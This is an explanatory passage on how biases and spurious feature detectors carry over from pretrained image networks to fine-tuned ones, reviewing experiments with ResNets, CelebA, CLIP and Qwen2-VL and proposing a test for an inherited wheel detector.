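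A network can also inherit a detector that makes its predictions worse. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) first explains this with a linear classifier. If the source classifier has a large weight for yellow squares and no target picture contains one, fine-tuning will not change that weight, so the classifier will still respond to yellow squares as it did before.

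They tested this in ResNet-18 by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and leaving the labels unchanged. They trained the network on these pictures, then fine-tuned it on other datasets that contained no such squares. They then added the square to test pictures and measured the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. If 270 of 900 correct answers became wrong, the score would be 30%. A square can also cause errors by covering something important, so they compared the results with those of a network whose source pictures had no squares.

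The square caused more errors in the networks with the altered source on every target dataset tested. The effect was strong when the copied layers were frozen and weaker when all layers were fine-tuned. Most of the other architectures tested were more resistant than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning. Adding squares at random to the target pictures, so that the squares no longer predicted any class, removed the effect under full fine-tuning but not when the layers were frozen.

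A second experiment used faces from CelebA, labeled "young" or "old". The biased source dataset contained 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. The unbiased one had 2,500 of each. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on 10,000 new faces, half of them young and half old. They made three versions of this target dataset, with 100%, 80% and 50% women, and gender did not predict age in any of them. In every case, the network trained on the biased source still relied on gender more than the other did, even when they fine-tuned all its layers.

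The last experiment by Salman and colleagues is the most relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, because they didn't alter the source dataset. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and networks trained on ImageNet respond strongly to the pattern. Salman and colleagues laid a fence pattern over test pictures from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include no fences. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch predicted the ten classes almost equally often. Networks fine-tuned from ImageNet predicted some classes far more often than others, whether or not the copied layers were frozen. Hats and yellow circles, which resemble tennis balls, had similar effects.

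This is good evidence of inheritance, because the from-scratch control showed that training on CIFAR-10 alone didn't produce the sensitivity. But Salman and colleagues tested whole networks and did not look for the units responsible. The fence detector does no harm on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures if none of them contains a fence, so a detector can be harmless or even useful on one test set and harmful on another. Similarly, in the example by Zhao and colleagues, a feature that looked the same in both datasets supported correct answers in one and wrong answers in the other.

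### How easily fine-tuning removes a bias

Later work found that the harm depends heavily on the target data. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) started with a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish men from women and fine-tuned it to recognise 11 other attributes in 1,024 CelebA pictures. They compared it with source networks trained on less gendered tasks, such as recognising hats. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate of false positives, which are pictures where the network reported an absent attribute.

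Starting from the gender network increased the bias for only four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The difference disappeared with more target data, at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Changing the mix of target pictures also worked. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a network pretrained without labels reported bags too often in men, with a difference in false positives of −0.46. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women in the training pictures to 30%, the difference shrank to −0.27 and the AUC stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was −0.05 and the AUC fell slightly to 0.85.

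They suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to find more persistent bias. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because the gender bias in the age experiment also survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. The two teams used different source networks, tasks and measures of bias, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

A fine-tuned network can also perform worse because of what its pretraining lacked. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two networks on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a collection from homes in many parts of the world. On Dollar Street test pictures, the network pretrained on ImageNet had the correct object among its top five answers 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the one pretrained on a more geographically varied dataset. Raising Dollar Street's share of the fine-tuning pictures to 20% brought the ImageNet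 network to 21.7%, so this small change to the target data mattered more than the choice of source network.

Evidence from models that combine images and text is mixed. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, adapted 29 versions of CLIP to answer questions about images and write captions. They found no consistent relation between a version's social biases before adaptation and those of the resulting model. The versions' internal representations also became more alike, which may explain why their original differences mattered little. By contrast, *SpurLens* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the frozen image encoder of Qwen2-VL. Misleading cues affected these classifiers about as much as the full model, so the encoder was probably responsible for much of the problem. This fits the yellow-square experiment, where freezing the layers preserved more of the bias.

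*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for frozen networks that could be used to find the features responsible. For each image the network misclassifies, the method calculates how each concept's activation would have to change to correct the answer. A misleading concept tends to need more activation when the network has missed a class, and less when it has wrongly reported that class. The method needs only class labels, so researchers don't have to know the bias beforehand. Applying it to a source network and its fine-tuned copy might show whether the same misleading concept affects both.

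### A combined test for one wheel detector

None of these experiments follows a single inherited unit from the source network to its effect on the target network's accuracy. For the wheel detector in a network fine-tuned from catalogue to webcam photographs, such a test could work as follows:

1. Find the wheel detector's near-duplicates in the source network by correlating its units with one another. Treat them all as one group.
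2. Fine-tune the source network on the webcam pictures several times, with a different random final layer each time.
3. Repeat this with the wheel group's incoming weights replaced by random ones of the same mean and variance. As a check, do the same with an equally large group of other units that are about as active.
4. Train several networks from scratch, using random weights of the same size as the source network's in each layer.
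5. Run the same pictures from both datasets through the source and target networks, and correlate the wheel units' activations. Paint out the wheels in some pictures to check that the activations fall.
6. Switch off the wheel group in the target networks and measure the accuracy for each class. Compare the result with switching off other groups of the same size.
7. Compare the networks from steps 2 and 3 throughout training. Include test pictures in which wheels are misleading, such as a mug in front of a bicycle.

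Step 3 measures the benefit of inheriting the wheel detector in particular. The from-scratch networks show whether the webcam pictures alone are enough to produce a wheel detector, and how much the whole inheritance helps. The check with other units is necessary because randomising any group of units disturbs the layers above.

The test needs far more pictures than the webcam part of Office-31 contains. If two networks each classify about 90% of pictures correctly, it takes roughly 1,800 test pictures for a difference of 2 percentage points to exceed twice its standard error. Testing both networks on the same pictures and counting only those on which they disagree can reduce this number.

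In the table, "reset networks" are those that started fine-tuning with random weights in the wheel group.

| Do the units detect wheels before and after? | Does switching them off lower accuracy? | Target networks compared with reset networks | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | more accurate | The target network uses the inherited wheel detector and benefits from it. |
| yes | yes | equally accurate, but faster to train | Inheriting the detector saved training time only. |
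| yes | yes | no difference | The network uses the detector, but would have learned a substitute without it. |
| yes | no | no difference | The detector survived, but there is no sign that the network uses it or benefits from it. |
| yes | no | more accurate | The detector helped during training and is no longer needed, or the group left out some duplicates. |
| yes | yes on ordinary pictures, but accuracy rises where wheels mislead | less accurate where wheels mislead | The detector is useful on ordinary pictures, but inheriting it does harm on others. |
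| no | yes | more accurate | The old weights were a good starting point for a new detector. |
| no | no | no difference | There is no evidence that anything useful was transferred through these units. |
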